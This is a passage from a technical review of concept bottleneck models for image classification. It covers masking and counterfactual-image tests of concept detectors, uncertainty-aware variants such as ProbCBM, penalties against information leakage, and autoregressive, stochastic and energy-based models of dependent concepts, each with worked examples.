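The standard model for the artificial shapes scored the worst possible 1.000 on the first test, but it mostly used the right shape according to the masks. The first test therefore measures how easily an attacker could mislead a detector more than it measures what evidence the detector normally uses. The concept embedding model scored better on the first test (0.724) but was much worse at separating one shape from another under the masks.

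For the birds, the evidence against the standard model is that covering an unrelated part changed its predictions almost as much as covering the relevant one. The change of 0.113 isn't suspiciously small by itself, because most concepts are absent. Suppose ten concepts describe wing colour and one is present. If hiding the wing changes that one from 1 to 0 and leaves the other nine at 0, the average change is only 0.1, even for a detector that uses only the wing.

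Later tests gave similar results. Saralajew and colleagues covered parts of birds in images and found that a concept embedding model's scores barely changed when the part supporting the concept was hidden. They also cite Jeon and colleagues, who found that label-free models' concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

### Familiar birds with one unfamiliar attribute

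Masked photographs look unnatural, so a detector may respond to the black patch. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *SUB* by generating realistic images of birds that break the usual correlations, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a guide bird that normally has a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts what noise to remove from each image. Where the two predictions are similar, the method replaces both with their average, and where they differ, it leaves them unchanged. It averages less as the images take shape, and discards the guide image at the end.

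For each pairing of a species and an attribute, Bader and colleagues generated 500 images, used a vision-language model to select the 50 best, and had people check samples. The set has 38,400 images of 33 species with 32 substituted attributes. Seventeen of these attributes are among the standard 112 CUB concepts, so they can be used to test existing models.

| Model and training labels | Reports the new attribute | Doesn't report the replaced one | Concept accuracy on CUB |
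|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, by species | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint, by species | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embeddings, by species | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Independent, by photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint, by photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The fall from 97% to 41% overstates the change, because the CUB figure includes absent concepts that a model gets right by answering "absent". The F1 score of 0.92 that Koh and colleagues reported for their CUB models is a fairer comparison, and the fall from that score is still very large.

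Generated images may also be harder for a model trained on photographs. That could explain some missed attributes, but not why the independent model still predicted the attribute that had been replaced about half the time. For the yellow-crowned blue jay, one model output exactly the concepts listed for an ordinary blue jay, apparently because it had recognised the species and reproduced its usual attributes.

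The second column is informative only together with the first. For example, a model with a separately trained network for each concept never predicted the replaced attribute, but it predicted the new one only 0.4% of the time because it nearly always predicted "absent".

Bader and colleagues also asked CLIP and similar vision-language models to choose one attribute from each group. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing. All the models chose the replaced attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, so pretraining on many more images had reduced the problem but not removed it.

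### Would another model understand the same concepts?

If several models share a list of concepts, the concept predictor of one should work with the label predictor of another. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) use this as a test in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They jointly trained five models on artificial images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and then swapped their concept predictors.

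| Weight of the concept loss, λ | Task accuracy, own f | Task accuracy, another model's f | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At low λ, each model encoded the classes in its own way, which no other model could decode. Training one g with five label predictors, each missing a random fifth of the concepts at every step, raised the swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 to 48.6%, but most of the mismatch between encodings remained. A higher λ eliminated it.

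On CUB with λ = 1, swapping lowered average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection there is mostly reliable. Their test shows that the detectors agree with the labels and with one another, but it doesn't show that they use the right pixels. For example, five detectors that all recognise a crow by its outline and output the crow's concepts would be interchangeable.

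Disagreement between detectors can help identify doubtful predictions. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five models gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Either of the two most confident models would have looked certain on its own. The concept also contributed to f's misclassification of the bird as a shiny cowbird, a similar dark bird.

### Better labels

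Labelling each image separately removes the fixed pattern that lets a network replace concepts with the class. On the playing cards, this clearly moved the relevance to the right part of the image. Individual labels didn't help on SUB, where models trained on CUB's individual labels found fewer of the new attributes than models trained on species-wide labels.

The quality of those labels is a likely reason. Bader and colleagues found that, for the 17 attributes in the test, individual workers had marked the attribute in only 57.5% of the photographs of species that officially have it. The cards had exact labels and, in the random version, appeared together only by chance. CUB's photographs still show the same 200 species, whose attributes occur together in nature. Separate labels therefore seem to help only if they are accurate and the images contain enough unusual combinations.

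### Smaller patches

A developer can also restrict what each detector receives. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual backbone with BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on a square of the image 9 to 33 pixels wide. Every concept score then comes from an identifiable patch, so locating that patch doesn't require a saliency map.

A separate classifier identified the species from the concept scores with 72% accuracy when the scores came from an ordinary backbone and 43% when they came from patches. The second figure is close to the 37.5% obtained from the workers' own answers, so most of the extra information about the species had come from combining distant parts of the image. Joint training restored some of this information and made the concepts less accurate.

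The patches didn't make the detectors use the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from a patch on the head. A small piece of a crow's head can be enough to identify the species, and the detector can then predict "black wing" without using the wing.

### Concepts tied to parts and objects

Ramachandram (2026) goes further in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* by assigning each concept to a named part. The model divides the photograph into 1,024 patches and builds a summary for each of 12 parts, such as the wing and the beak. It predicts "black wing" from the wing summary alone. The 19 concepts for overall size and shape have no single location, so the model predicts them from a summary of the whole bird.

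For each part, a patch gets the score

match + log(b) − d²/(2σ²)

where "match" measures how well the patch's features fit the part, b estimates whether the patch belongs to the bird, and d is its distance from the part's usual position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights for the summary. The initial σ is 5 patches, so a patch 10 patches away loses 2 points, which multiplies its weight by e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The usual positions and the values of σ can change during training.

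The distance term keeps the 12 summaries from all settling on the same spot, but doesn't reliably place them on the right parts. That requires some photographs with marked parts, and an additional loss that pulls the centre of each part's weights towards its mark. With marks on 0.5% of the training images, about 27 photographs, the rate at which the model pointed to the right part rose from near chance to about three quarters of the rate with every image marked. Task accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the fully supervised model's.

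Other designs are less strict. DOT-CBM, which Ramachandram describes, learns how strongly to connect each concept with each patch, so any concept can still use any patch. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) learns one typical image feature for each concept and uses it to find the region from which to predict that concept. The paper reports better localisation with comparable task accuracy. DCBM predicts from regions outlined by a segmentation model, and SALF-CBM produces a map for every concept. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) says both show where a concept occurs but offer limited ways to measure how much each region contributes to the label.

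Better localisation shows where a model draws its features from, but not what those features contain. Ramachandram's backbone is a transformer, a network that exchanges information between all patches before the part summaries are built, so the features stored at the wing can include information about the head. Masking the head before the image enters the backbone, or testing the model on SUB, would show whether the "black wing" detector still depends on the head.

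## Why predict a distribution for each concept instead of a single score?

Two photographs can both get a probability of 0.5 for "black wing", but for different reasons. In one, the bird's body hides its wings, so no detector could determine their colour. This uncertainty comes from the image and is called aleatoric. The other shows the wing clearly, but the species is unlike any in the training data, so the detector hasn't learned to classify it. This uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training and is called epistemic. More labelled examples would help with the unfamiliar species but not with the hidden wing, which needs another photograph.

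A user can't tell from a single score whether the model has a problem, or which one. Predicting a distribution can show how sure the model is. It can also limit leakage, because adding random variation to a concept's value makes it harder to encode extra information there.

### Telling an ambiguous image from an ignorant model

A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several detectors and compare their answers. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do this with entropy, H, which is highest (1 bit) at a probability of 0.5. For M detectors with probabilities pₘ and average p̄,

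H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The average entropy of the individual detectors measures ambiguity, and the rest of the total measures how much the detectors disagree. If five detectors all output 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it ambiguity. If they output 0.02, 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 and 0.98, their average output is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.31 bits are ambiguity and 0.69 are disagreement. Outputs like these suggest that the detectors have learned different rules for the concept, not that the image is unclear.

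*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to text. Five small concept predictors share one frozen language model, and the variance of their predictions measures ignorance. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree, which measures ambiguity. The lowest and highest of the five predictions form an interval for each concept, and a linear label predictor f can turn these intervals into a range for the label score.

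Suppose the crow model has intervals of 0.85 to 0.95 for black wing, 0.5 to 0.8 for red belly and 0.7 to 0.9 for thick beak. With weights of 3, −4 and 1 and a constant of −1, the lowest possible score is 2.55 − 3.2 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.95 and the highest is 2.85 − 2.0 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.75. The range includes zero, so we can't tell from the five predictors whether the bird is a crow.

On restaurant reviews, the smallest model's ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown". The best existing method reached 0.36, but the comparison favours the new model because it was trained on annotator disagreement. The model's measure of ignorance had a correlation of only 0.25 with its errors, compared with 0.20 for the best existing method, so it is a weak guide to which predictions are wrong. The model was also slightly less accurate than a standard bottleneck model (68.2%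 compared with 70.4%).

### A cloud of points for every concept

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal mainly with ambiguous images. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept by a normal distribution over vectors of 16 numbers. For each image, the concept predictor g outputs a mean vector and a variance for each of the 16 numbers. It then draws 50 random vectors z from this distribution and compares each one with two learned reference points, a positive anchor z⁺ for "present" and a negative anchor z⁻ for "absent":

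p(present | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here σ is the sigmoid function and a is a learned positive number. A vector closer to the positive anchor gets a probability above 0.5. The concept's probability is the average over the 50 vectors, and its uncertainty is the geometric mean of the 16 variances.

In a one-dimensional version, suppose the anchors are at +1 and −1 and a = 5. A point at 0.2 is 1.2 from the negative anchor and 0.8 from the positive one, so its probability is σ(5 × 0.4) = 0.88. A point at −0.2 gets 0.12. An image whose points fall at 0.2 and −0.2 therefore has an average probability of 0.5, and so does an image whose points fall at 0.8 and −0.8. But the second image's distribution is much wider, so its uncertainty is higher.

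Cross-entropy alone would let the variances shrink to zero, so training adds a small penalty that pulls each distribution towards a standard normal. Kim and colleagues use two anchors because a single positive anchor would only push absent concepts away from it. Variance would then grow with distance from the anchor, even for concepts that were clearly absent.

To predict the species, the model joins one sampled vector per concept, passes the joined vector through a linear layer and measures the output's distance to a learned anchor for each species. It averages the resulting probabilities over the 50 samples. Because the layer is linear, the concept variances determine the spread of the species vector, so a user can trace uncertainty about the species back to particular concepts. When the user corrects a concept, the model replaces that concept's samples with the correct anchor, which has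 no variance, and the uncertainty about the species falls. The calculation assumes that the concepts vary independently, whereas *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lets them vary together.

Training is sequential, except that while f learns, each concept's sample has a 50% chance of being replaced by the anchor for its true label. This prepares f for corrections.

### Tests with hidden parts

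The table shows accuracy on CUB (birds) and AwA2 (animals). For AwA2, Kim and colleagues kept only the 45 attributes that can be seen in a photograph.

| Model | CUB concepts | CUB species | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, sequential | 95.6% | 70.8% | 97.5% | 87.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 95.4% | 75.9% | | |
| ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% | 97.5% | 88.0% |

The distributions contributed little to this accuracy. A version with the same vectors but no randomness matched ProbCBM's 88.0% on AwA2 and scored 67.7% on smaller CUB images, compared with ProbCBM's 68.0%.

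To test the uncertainties, Kim and colleagues covered a square of 64 by 64 pixels in the centre of each image and counted how often uncertainty rose. Uncertainty about both concepts and species rose for a larger share of images in ProbCBM than in the standard model, the embedding model or a standard model with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and compares repeated predictions. The results aren't fully comparable, because they measured uncertainty by variance in ProbCBM and by entropy in the others. The test also doesn't show that the right concepts became uncertain. Many CUB detectors respond to the whole bird, so covering its belly could raise the uncertainty about its beak.

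A more specific test used images of handwritten digits, where each digit is a concept. In the examples shown, covering the top half of one digit sharply raised the uncertainty of that digit's concept. The results for individual photographs were also sensible. Two birds with hidden legs had wide distributions for "buff leg" that lay between the anchors. A deer without visible horns or spots had high uncertainty for both concepts, although deer are labeled as having both.

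The uncertainties also helped find mistakes. When Kim and colleagues sorted the test images into ten groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had lower concept and species accuracy. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first raised species accuracy faster than correcting them in random order.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* reports some evidence against the method. In a few sampled images, ProbCBM often had low uncertainty for concepts that were hard to see. The sample is small and the paper proposes a competing method, so this shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

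### Stopping a value from carrying more than its concept

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ProbCBM doesn't solve leakage. Its sixteen numbers per concept can hold plenty of information beyond the concept itself, and the training objective does little to prevent this.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that leakage also occurs in ordinary models because their training objective doesn't restrict what information passes through the concept layer. The concept loss requires the value zⱼ to predict concept cⱼ, but doesn't prevent zⱼ from containing other information. In the extreme case, zⱼ could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be read from it.

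The paper's remedy, the Minimal CBM, penalises I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that the value carries about the image once the true concept is known. It sets a fixed target tⱼ for each yes-or-no concept, +3 for present and −3 for absent. The concept predictor outputs a mean mⱼ(x), and training adds random noise with a variance of 1 before passing the value on. The penalty is the divergence between this distribution and one centred on the target. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, that is half the squared distance between their means, so training minimises

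L_Y + βL_C + (γ/2) Σⱼ (mⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

where L_Y and L_C are the label and concept losses, and β and γ are weights.

The noise matters as much as the penalty. In the cat-and-dog example, f multiplied tiny differences between "fur" and "tail" by 100, which separated the cat and dog scores by 4 points. With this noise on both values, the score would vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 141, which would hide the 4-point difference. To make the difference clearer, g would have to move its means further from their targets, and the penalty grows with the square of that distance.

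The variance in a Minimal CBM is always 1, so it doesn't show how uncertain a concept prediction is for a particular image. A user would have to judge that from the mean or the concept probability computed from it.

In the experiments, some relevant properties were deliberately left out of the concept set. The leakage score is the share of uncertainty about those properties that the concept values remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In Shapes3d, a dataset of artificial scenes, the task was to predict an object's shape, and the omitted properties were the colours of the floor and walls. Each cell gives the leakage score, then task accuracy.

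| Model | Shapes3d | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% / 100% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% | 1.4% / 91.1% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% / 100% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 90.6% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% / 32.2% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 0.9% / 90.1% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% / 30.1% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

The penalty worked best on the artificial scenes of Shapes3d and hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10. On Shapes3d, the leakage score fell to 2.5% with a low γ, but accuracy stayed at 100%, while two models that reduce concepts to yes or no before predicting the label reached only 29.7% accuracy. The low-γ model must still have been passing on the object's shape, which the leakage score doesn't measure.

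The loss of accuracy at higher γ is partly intended, since it shows how little information the chosen concepts contain about the label. But the penalty also removed some information about the concepts themselves. On CUB, concept accuracy fell from 96.3% for the ordinary model to 95.8% at high γ.

Corrections became simpler and generally more useful. Setting a concept to "present" means setting its value to +3, so the developer no longer needs percentiles of the training values. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, Minimal CBMs with low or medium γ gained most from corrections, particularly when only some concepts had been corrected, while the ordinary model's error could rise after several corrections. On AwA2, where little information had leaked to begin with, the models responded almost identically to corrections.

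### Penalising all information about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* starts from the same concern but uses a broader penalty. With Z for the features inside the network, C for the concepts and Y for the label, training tries to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − βI(X; C)

The first two terms reward features for predicting the concepts and concepts for predicting the label. The last penalises all the information the concepts contain about the image X, including the information they are meant to contain. Suppose the value for "black wing" contains 3 bits of information about the image, and 1 of them encodes whether the wing is black. The Minimal CBM penalises the 2 extra bits, while this objective penalises all 3, and only its other terms favour keeping the useful one.

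The paper tests two versions of the penalty on existing designs, using CUB, AwA2 and aPY (photographs of everyday objects). The table shows task accuracy without the penalty and with the version that estimates I(X; C) directly. The autoregressive model predicts concepts one after another.

| Design | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 87.6% → 87.4% | 79.7% → 86.0% |
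| Hard concepts, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 83.6% → 83.4% | |
| ProbCBM | 71.8% → 73.4% | 88.0% → 88.3% | 86.3% → 86.8% |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 88.4% → 87.9% | 87.3% → 87.9% |
| No bottleneck | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

On AwA2, this version lowered task accuracy for three of seven designs and concept accuracy for five, although the paper says that the penalised models consistently outperform the originals. The CUB gains are also uncertain. Three of the unpenalised CUB results match those of Kim and colleagues to the last digit, including the variation between runs. Yet one of the three is for a different kind of embedding model from theirs, and another is for a jointly trained model, whereas they trained theirs sequentially. If the paper took these results from the earlier work, different training settings could explain part of the improvement.

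The evidence on leakage is stronger for some designs than others. One measure checks whether a concept's value predicts other concepts better than its true label would. On CUB, the score fell from 4.69 to 2.00 for the soft joint model and from 4.30 to 2.57 for ProbCBM, but only from 3.77 to 3.69 for the hard independent model. The first two models started with similar scores, which suggests that ProbCBM's distributions did little by themselves to prevent leakage.

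The reason for the improvement isn't clear. The penalty should reduce how much information the concepts contain about the image, but the penalised models' concepts often contained more than the ordinary models' concepts. The paper suggests that ordinary models compress too much and discard useful features. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive, and the paper uses 0.5.

Its account of interventions has a similar problem. It says accuracy rises steadily with each correction, and reports that average accuracy over all stages of correction on CUB was 54.4% for the soft joint model and 64.6% with the penalty. Both averages are lower than the accuracies the table gives for the same designs without corrections, which would be impossible if accuracy rose steadily from those figures.

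### Are the uncertainties calibrated?

The usual test of calibration sorts predictions into bins by probability and compares the average probability in each bin with how often the concepts were present. The result depends on where the bins are divided. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are 0.6 and the concept is present 80% of the time, while the other half are 0.8 and the concept is present 60% of the time. The average probability and the overall frequency are both 0.7, so the measured error is zero, but splitting the bin at 0.7 would give an error of 0.2.

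Debole and colleagues measure calibration without bins by sorting the predictions, adding up the deviations in order, and taking the range of the running total. Their model, which combines a vision-language model with a few expert labels, was the best calibrated on every dataset except Shapes3d, where it came second. LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which use machine-made labels, were generally worse calibrated.

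The evidence for the other methods is weaker. Kim and colleagues show that higher uncertainty goes with more errors, but they don't report calibration error. A model can rank its predictions correctly by uncertainty and still be overconfident about all of them. The Minimal CBM paper examines calibration only on an artificial dataset of four spirals, where the ordinary model often gave several mutually exclusive classes probabilities near 1 and the minimal model didn't. But the ordinary model treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question, while the minimal model chose among all four, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

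CUB's species-wide labels make the question harder to settle. When a bird's leg is hidden, a calibration test on these labels would penalise an appropriately uncertain prediction of 0.5 and reward a confident guess based on the species. Testing whether a model's uncertainty reflects what is hidden requires labels for individual photographs, ideally from several people, because annotators are often unsure too.

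Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, address errors in the concept labels that language models produce. Their method estimates each label's uncertainty, with guarantees that don't assume a particular data distribution, and accounts for it when training the bottleneck model.

Confidence scores can be useful without being calibrated. Chatterjee and colleagues gave language models a list of attributes that a vision-language model had detected in photographs of places such as parks and coffee shops. When the list had ten attributes, adding the raw matching score for each one raised the F1 score for identifying the place by 6 to 26 percentage points. The scores worked much less well when attached to the wrong attributes, so the language models were using them to weigh the evidence.

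### What the extra machinery costs

ProbCBM takes little compute to run because the backbone processes each image only once, and the 50 samples pass through only the small final layers. A developer can also skip the sampling and use the means. On CUB, this changed species accuracy only from 68.0% to 67.9%, and the uncertainties are still available because they come directly from the variances. ProbCBM has 12.5 million parameters, compared with 15.6 million for the concept embedding model.

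Detecting gaps in what a model has learned usually takes more computation. Five independent detectors take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and Monte Carlo dropout needs repeated passes through the network, 50 in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the computation by sharing a frozen language model among the predictors, but predictors that share features may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

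The two information penalties add work mainly during training. The Minimal CBM needs few or no extra parameters, but a developer has to choose γ, and real datasets have no labels for the omitted properties that might be leaking. The paper suggests choosing it by measuring whether one concept's value predicts the others too well, which requires only the concept labels. Across the paper's five datasets, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.90 with the leakage score. The developer could raise γ until the measure stops falling, checking at each step how much concept accuracy has been lost.

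## How can a model represent concepts that depend on one another?

Suppose a basic concept bottleneck model fails to detect the yellow on a yellow warbler, and a user sets "yellow body" to present. The model's value for "yellow crown" stays the same, even though a bird with a yellow body is more likely to have a yellow crown. The concept predictor g predicts each concept from the image alone, so the user has to correct every yellow part separately.

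Models with hard concepts can also give the label predictor f combinations of concepts that no real animal has. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with fur and scales. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves both at a probability of 0.5. A model that draws each concept separately will give the animal both fur and scales a quarter of the time, and neither another quarter of the time. With soft concepts, f can at least learn that when both probabilities are 0.5, the animal has either fur or scales.

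### Predicting concepts one after another

The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts in a fixed order. A small network for each concept receives the image features and the values of all earlier concepts:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Suppose a model predicts "yellow body" first, with a probability of 0.4, and then gives "yellow crown" a probability of 0.9 if the body is yellow and 0.15 if it isn't. Without corrections, the probability of a yellow crown is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45. If a user marks the body as yellow, the crown's probability rises to 0.9.

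Correcting a later concept also affects earlier ones, but this takes an extra step. The model draws 200 sets of concepts with the corrected values fixed, then weights each set by the probability it would have given those values. If the user confirms that the crown is yellow, sets with a yellow body get a weight of 0.9 and the others get 0.15. The probability of a yellow body then rises from 0.4 to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.8.

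The model learns g and f independently. The true values of the earlier concepts are available during g's training, so it requires no sampling. Training f on g's outputs would require drawing complete sets of concepts at every step, and each set takes 112 sequential predictions on the bird dataset (CUB). *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* gives this extra computation as the reason for independent training. The sequential predictions also slow the model at test time, when it took about 15 times as long as an ordinary model on CUB.

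Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They measured concept accuracy more strictly than usual, counting an example as correct only if the model predicted every concept correctly.

| Model | Hospital, all concepts right | Hospital, label | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, label |
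|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The large gain in concept accuracy on the birds is partly due to the dataset. CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so its 200 species produce at most 200 patterns of concepts, and the first few values nearly determine the rest. The comparison with the soft model on the birds is also uneven, because the soft model used a linear f and the hard models used a two-layer network.

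### A joint distribution over the logits

The stochastic model describes the logits of all the concepts with one multivariate normal distribution. For each image, g outputs a mean μ for each logit and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together. Training has four parts.

First, the model draws M sets of logits η from the distribution by computing η = μ + Lε, where ε is standard normal noise and L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. This form guarantees a valid covariance matrix and lets gradients pass through the random draw to μ and L.

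Next, it calculates the likelihood of the true concepts by multiplying their probabilities within each draw and averaging the products over the draws:

concept loss = −log [(1/M) Σₘ Πᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾)]

Multiplying the concept probabilities within each draw, then averaging the products across draws, captures the dependence between concepts. Suppose one draw gives the body and crown each a 0.9 probability of being yellow, and another gives each a probability of 0.1. The likelihood that both are yellow is then (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Multiplying the two average probabilities, which are both 0.5, would give only 0.25.

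The model then turns the logits into hard concepts by drawing a 0 or 1 for each, which limits leakage. This random draw has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax method, which passes the zeros and ones to f but computes the gradient as if f had received a smooth approximation. The label error can therefore still update g, which allows joint training.

Finally, a penalty discourages large off-diagonal entries in the precision matrix Σ⁻¹. A zero entry means that two logits are unrelated once all the others are known. For example, the entry for crown and belly colour would be zero if they were related only through overall body colour. The penalty favours such simple structures and reduces overfitting.

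The covariance matrix can differ for each image or be the same for all images. A global matrix is easy to display and inspect, but using one assumes that the concepts are related in the same way in every image. For 112 concepts, either kind of matrix has 6,328 distinct variances and covariances, and this number grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts.

### What a correction does

When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the others with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution. For two concepts, it is

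new μ₂ = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁)

where η₁ is the corrected logit, Σ₁₁ is the first logit's variance and Σ₂₁ is the covariance between the two. Suppose "yellow body" has a mean of −0.5 and "yellow crown" has a mean of −0.2, both with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Setting the body's logit to 1.5 moves the crown's mean to

−0.2 + 0.8 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 1.4

The sigmoid turns these means into probabilities of about 0.45 before the correction and 0.80 after it. The correction also reduces uncertainty about the crown, lowering its variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

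A user marks a concept as present without giving a logit, so the model needs a rule for choosing one. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits on the training set, but this can move related concepts in the wrong direction. If the body's logit is already 3 and the 95th percentile is 2.5, confirming that the body is yellow lowers the body's logit by 0.5 and the crown's by 0.4. This can happen often with rare concepts. If 10% of images show a concept and the model ranks them all above the rest, half of those images have logits above the 95th percentile.

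*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* instead requires every corrected logit to move in the right direction and stay within a 99% confidence region around the predicted means. It chooses the logits that make the user's corrections most likely within these limits. For a single concept, the region extends 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the body's logit would move from −0.5 to 2.08, which would raise the crown's mean to 1.86 and its probability to about 0.87. When the user corrects several concepts, the region also depends on their covariances, and a numerical optimiser finds the best logits. These logits are used only to update the other concepts, and f receives the user's corrections as zeros and ones.

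### Accuracy, corrections and speed

The table compares the models before any corrections. The CIFAR-10 concepts are 143 phrases from GPT-3, with labels from CLIP.

| Model | CUB concepts | CUB species | CIFAR-10 concepts | CIFAR-10 objects | Relative test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95.0% | 67.7% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 1 |
| Concept embeddings | 95.1% | 69.6% | 85.1% | 72.2% | 1 |
| Autoregressive | 95.3% | 69.2% | 85.3% | 68.9% | 15 |
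| Stochastic, global | 95.0% | 68.2% | 85.9% | 70.7% | 1 |
| Stochastic, per image | 95.2% | 69.9% | 86.0% | 71.7% | 1 |

The models differ little in accuracy before corrections, so the stochastic model's main advantage is how it responds to them. When users corrected the most uncertain concepts first, its concept and task accuracy rose faster than the other models', especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or passed it in task accuracy only after nearly every concept had been corrected, probably because the autoregressive model's f had learned from true concepts. The stochastic version with a separate covariance matrix for each image did better on photographs, while the global version did slightly better on artificial data generated with one fixed covariance matrix.

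The comparison was less favourable to concept embedding models than it could have been. These models are usually given true concept values during training, but the experiment left this step out so that no model would be trained specifically for corrections.

### Scoring whole combinations with energies

A normal distribution can represent only linear relations between logits. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use neural networks to score combinations of image, concepts and label. Each score is an energy, and lower energy means a better match. The model has three kinds:

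- The class energy measures how well a label fits the image.
- The concept energy measures how well each concept value fits the image.
- The global energy measures how well the concepts fit one another and the label.

To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest weighted sum of the three. Trying every combination would be impossible, so the model allows values between 0 and 1, improves them by gradient descent while keeping the networks fixed, and rounds the result.

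In a small example without the label, all weights are 1. The image slightly favours "absent" for both concepts, and a mismatch between body and crown adds 2 to the energy.

| Yellow body | Yellow crown | Concept energy | Global energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The model first predicts that neither the body nor the crown is yellow. Once the user marks the body as yellow, only the last two rows remain, and the one with the lower energy has a yellow crown. Each combination's probability is proportional to e^(−energy), so the correction raises the probability of a yellow crown from 0.38 to e^(−0.6)/(e^(−0.6) + e^(−2.4)) = 0.86.

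Users can apply the same method to other questions about what the model has learned. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the model can estimate the probability that a Kentucky warbler with a black bill also has a black crown. A user could compare such estimates with a field guide.

This flexibility requires more computation. Each prediction needs a search instead of one pass through the network, although the backbone processes the image only once. Training the global energy would ideally compare the true combination of concepts and species with every alternative. With 112 concepts and 200 species, there are 2¹¹² × 200 possible combinations, so Xu and colleagues use a sample of them.

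Xu and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than earlier models on real datasets, but a later test by Skirzyński and colleagues was less favourable. Skirzyński's team trained the model on their artificial robots, using the seven concepts that determine a robot's type. They then supplied true values for the uncertain concepts most likely to change the prediction.

| Concepts corrected | Standard model | Energy-based model |
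|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 85.0% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 85.4% |
| All | 92.0% | 91.0% |

The energy-based model started out more accurate than the standard model, but its accuracy fell by 2.3 points after the first correction. A likely reason is that it stops using the image directly to predict the label once a concept is corrected. The fall is small compared with the variation between runs, unlike the standard model's gain of 7.3 points. With an incomplete concept set, the energy-based model's accuracy without corrections was only 74.0%. Retraining it without the concept terms raised accuracy by 8 points, which suggests that learning the incomplete concepts had made its image features less useful.

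### Adding a covariance matrix to a finished model

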